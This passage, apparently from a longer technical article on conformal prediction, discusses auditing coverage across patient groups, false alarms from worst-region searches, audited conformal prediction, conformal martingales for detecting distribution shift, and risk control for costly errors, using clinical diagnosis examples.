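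The separate threshold did worse because the group had few calibration patients, and in such cases the standard method returns an infinite interval. Zhong and colleagues considered this useless at the bedside and used the largest observed score as the threshold instead. Coverage is then n/(n + 1) for a group with n calibration cases, or 80% for four patients. They fixed most of these failures by pooling scores across training runs. A deployer should still check whether their own software caps the threshold at the largest observed score without a warning.

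An audit report also has to state which method failed. The abstract of this paper attributes shortfalls in 57 of 68 combinations of group, model and target to thresholds set for the whole population. The detailed results make this unlikely, because for one model and one cohort those thresholds fell more than a point short in only 6 of 18 combinations, which limits the total to 56. The 57 probably also include failures of the separate thresholds.

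### Searching for the worst region

An auditor who checks many groups and reports the worst result will find an apparent problem even when there is none. If each of 100 groups has 384 labelled cases and a true coverage of exactly 90%, the lowest observed coverage will usually be about 86%.

The problem grows when the auditor searches through regions that nobody defined beforehand. Worst-slab coverage, a common diagnostic, takes many random directions in the space of inputs. Along each one it looks for the slice with the lowest coverage, among slices that contain at least a set share of the cases. Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, tested it on simulated data with eight input variables, one of which determined the noise. They compared intervals of constant width, which have uneven coverage, with ideal intervals that have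 90% coverage at every input. With 1,500 test cases, the results were:

| Diagnostic | Constant width | Ideal intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-slab coverage | 74% | 79% |
| Average gap across clusters of similar inputs | 1.6 points | 1.4 points |
| Held-out classifier | 9.1 points | −0.5 points |
| True average gap | 9.8 points | 0 points |

Worst-slab coverage falsely indicated a serious failure, and still did to some extent with 50,000 cases. The average over clusters was nearly the same for both methods because the clusters did not group cases by the one variable that mattered.

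Braun and colleagues propose the classifier in the third row. It learns to predict from the input whether coverage is above or below 90%. The auditor then measures actual coverage on cases the classifier has not seen. In the earlier example with groups A and B, a good classifier would place A above 90% and B below it. The estimate would be

0.8 × (0.95 − 0.90) + 0.2 × (0.90 − 0.70) = 0.08,

or eight points, which is the true average gap.

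Separating the search from the measurement prevents the false alarm. Braun and colleagues use cross-validation, which trains several classifiers and tests each on the data it was not trained on, so every label is used for both search and measurement. Apart from chance error, the estimate cannot exceed the true gap, but it can be too low if the classifier is poor. On eight real datasets, gradient-boosted trees found about twice as much unevenness as clustering. An estimate near zero is therefore weaker evidence of no gap than a clearly positive estimate is of a gap.

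The pattern the classifier finds does not prove that a named group is affected. Before making a claim about a group found this way, the auditor should measure the group's coverage on fresh labels. The three-point margin requires about 384 of them.

### Audited conformal prediction

A deployer can also use such a classifier to improve the prediction sets. In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) start with an old model and a small labelled sample from the population where it is now used. They train an audit model on one part of the sample to predict whether the old model's top answer is right, and they use the other part as the calibration set.

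In one version, the audit model's estimate replaces the old model's confidence. If the old model gives "tumour" a probability of 98% but the audit model's estimate that this is correct is 70%, the method uses 70% for "tumour" and 30% for "no tumour". Ordinary calibration then guarantees marginal coverage. Another version uses the fitted thresholds of Gibbs and colleagues to guarantee coverage within groups defined by the audit model's estimate, such as all cases where that estimate is at most 50%.

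Coverage among truly unreliable cases depends on how well the audit model identifies them. The shortfall from the target is at most (1 + α) times the share of all cases that the audit model misclassifies, divided by the share that is truly unreliable. If 20% of cases are truly unreliable and the audit model misclassifies 5% of all cases, the bound allows coverage to fall 27.5 points below a 90% target. The theorem therefore guarantees little unless the audit model is very accurate.

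The experiments were more encouraging. In one, 90% of the tissue images came from the hospital where the old model was trained and 10% from another, with 200 to 2,000 labelled images. All the methods had 90% coverage overall. On images where the old model was unreliable, ordinary conformal prediction fell well below 90%, while the audited versions did better with sets of similar size. Retraining the model instead gave larger sets that did not separate easy images from hard ones.

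The "unknown shift" in the title is between the old model's training data and its present use. The new labels must come from the present population and be exchangeable with the cases that follow, so another shift after calibration would break this guarantee too. The method also splits a small sample in two, and Zhou and colleagues say that a good audit model can be hard to train when labels are very scarce.

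### Monitoring with a running bet

An audit applies to the period its labels come from. To detect later changes, a deployer can run a conformal test martingale, which tracks the wealth of an imaginary gambler who starts with one dollar and bets against exchangeability each time a true answer arrives.

The bets are on the conformal p-values described earlier, which are small when the true answer's score is unusually high. Here the method breaks ties at random. If the data are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, use bets that multiply the gambler's money by

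1 + ε(p − 0.5),

where ε is −1, 0 or 1 and has to be chosen before p is known. With ε = −1, a p-value of 0.1 multiplies the money by 1.4 and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. The average factor is exactly 1 under exchangeability, so no strategy can expect a profit. By a result called Ville's inequality, the probability that the money ever reaches c dollars is then at most 1/c. An alarm at 100 dollars therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever being false, however long the monitoring lasts.

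In the earlier example, normally distributed errors grow by half and coverage falls from 90% to 73%. The bet with ε = −1 then typically gains about 8% per case, so one dollar grows to 100 dollars after about 60 labelled cases. By then the prediction sets have missed about 17 answers, compared with about six at 90% coverage.

The same bet typically loses about 4% per case while nothing is wrong. After 1,000 stable cases, so little money is left that the alarm takes about 660 cases to sound once the data shift. Spreading the money over several values of ε, including 0, reduces this loss. But *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) proves that standard conformal martingales can have a detection delay proportional to the time before the change. The paper's alternative starts a new bet at every step, each with a small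 share of the original dollar, so earlier losses don't reduce the money available for new bets. Its delay grows only with the logarithm of the time before the change. In a simulation with a fixed score, it was about 350 times faster when the change came at the latest point tested. The theory assumes independent data and a single change.

An ordinary martingale raises an alarm for any detectable change, including one that increases coverage. WATCH avoids some of these alarms by giving calibration cases likelihood-ratio weights, which it estimates and updates during deployment. Its main martingale instead tests whether the relation between input and answer is unchanged and the weights are right. A second martingale uses only the inputs and determines when the weighting starts. If both raise an alarm, the likely cause is a covariate shift too extreme for the weights to correct, while an alarm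 from the main one alone is more likely due to a concept shift.

In a test on medical expenditure data, a shift in the mix of people made ordinary intervals wider than necessary and triggered an alarm from the ordinary martingale. The weighted martingale raised no alarm, and its intervals became narrower while coverage stayed at the target. With a 1% limit on false alarms, the weighted martingale detected concept shifts after an average of 116 to 190 cases across three datasets, compared with 537 to 803 for a test that tracks misses directly. Most of this advantage disappeared when both methods were allowed one false alarm every 20,000 cases on average, and on one dataset they were equally fast.

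The bound on false alarms also requires that, given the values of all past cases, the next case does not depend on their order. The first four versions of the WATCH paper left out this condition. The covariate shifts in these tests satisfy it, but a system whose most recent results influence which cases it gets next may violate it.

### What a silent monitor can hide

A martingale that uses scores can detect only changes that appear in the true answers it receives. Suppose doctors stop taking biopsies when the prediction set contains only "harmless mole". If the classifier starts to miss melanomas in those patients, the missed cases never reach the monitor. The martingale on inputs will also miss the change if the images look the same as before. As with the bank's random loans, biopsies from a small random sample of these patients would provide true answers for this group, but they would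 put people through a procedure they probably do not need.

Changes in small groups can also go unnoticed. If coverage falls from 90% to zero for a group that makes up 2% of patients, the overall miss rate rises only from 10% to 11.8%. The simple bet with ε = −1 would still typically lose money and probably never raise an alarm. A separate martingale for the group would detect the change faster, but it can update only when labels arrive for that group.

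The detection delay also depends on the choice of score. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that reducing each case to a single score generally loses information and so lengthens the delay. The exception is a score equivalent to the likelihood ratio between the data after the change and before it, but nobody knows that ratio in advance.

### Misses that cost more than others

Coverage counts every miss equally. Suppose that at each of two clinics, 100 of 1,000 prediction sets omit the right diagnosis, so both can report 90% coverage. At the first clinic, 98 of the misses confuse two harmless conditions and two omit a melanoma. At the second, 60 of the misses omit a melanoma.

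Class-conditional coverage helps if the severe cases form a class of their own with enough examples. Conformal risk control, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2022, is more flexible. The deployer assigns a cost to each error, with a maximum of B, such that a larger set never costs more than a smaller one. The method picks the lowest threshold for which

(total cost on the calibration set + B) / (n + 1) ≤ r.

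The expected loss on the next case is then at most r. Adding B treats the next case as if it had the largest possible loss. If the loss is 1 for every miss and 0 otherwise, the method is ordinary split conformal prediction.

Suppose a clinic assigns a loss of 50 to a missed melanoma and 1 to any other miss, and wants an average loss of at most 0.5 per patient. With 999 calibration patients, their total loss can be at most 450, which allows, for example, eight missed melanomas and 50 other misses.

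Risk control, like coverage, requires exchangeability, and its guarantee is also an average, so losses can be high in one group even when the guarantee holds. It also needs more calibration data as the largest possible loss rises. If one kind of error has a loss of 10,000 and the limit on average loss is still 0.5, the method needs at least 19,999 calibration cases before it can return anything smaller than the full set of answers.

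The same difficulty affects any check of rare failures. To be 95% confident that an error occurs in fewer than one in 10,000 cases, an auditor needs about 30,000 labelled cases, none showing the error. A few hundred labels can support a claim about 90% coverage, but they provide almost no evidence that an error is that rare.

### Is a conditional promise better than none?

Supporters of conformal prediction contrast it with the softmax values that neural networks usually report as confidence, which add up to one but need not match how often the answers are right. Bellotti and Zhao (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI*, regard conformal methods as extremely beneficial for trustworthy AI because their uncertainty is well calibrated. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) reports experimental evidence that people can use the sets effectively. It also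 criticises an earlier study whose researchers picked the test images by hand, which breaks exchangeability.

Kladny and colleagues warn that clinicians and regulators can misread even a valid guarantee, and they call for reporting standards that state what a deployed system can and cannot be expected to do. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, compare the problem with confidence intervals, which even researchers often misinterpret. They add that a prediction set does not show which of its answers is most credible, so it is unclear how a doctor should choose among them. A calibrated probability would let the doctor weigh a small chance of melanoma against the downsides of a biopsy.

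The calibrated probabilities that critics prefer also become unreliable when new cases differ from old ones, and calibrating them for every kind of patient also takes a great deal of data. Conformal prediction at least gives an exact statement for small samples, and a few hundred new labels can show that it is false.

The conditional promise is therefore probably better than a raw score wherever true answers keep arriving and someone checks the predictions against them. Without those answers, nobody would notice if the promise failed, and people could trust a 90% guarantee more than they would a raw score. The deployer can then still report the coverage measured during calibration, with its date, but should not present it as a guarantee about current cases.
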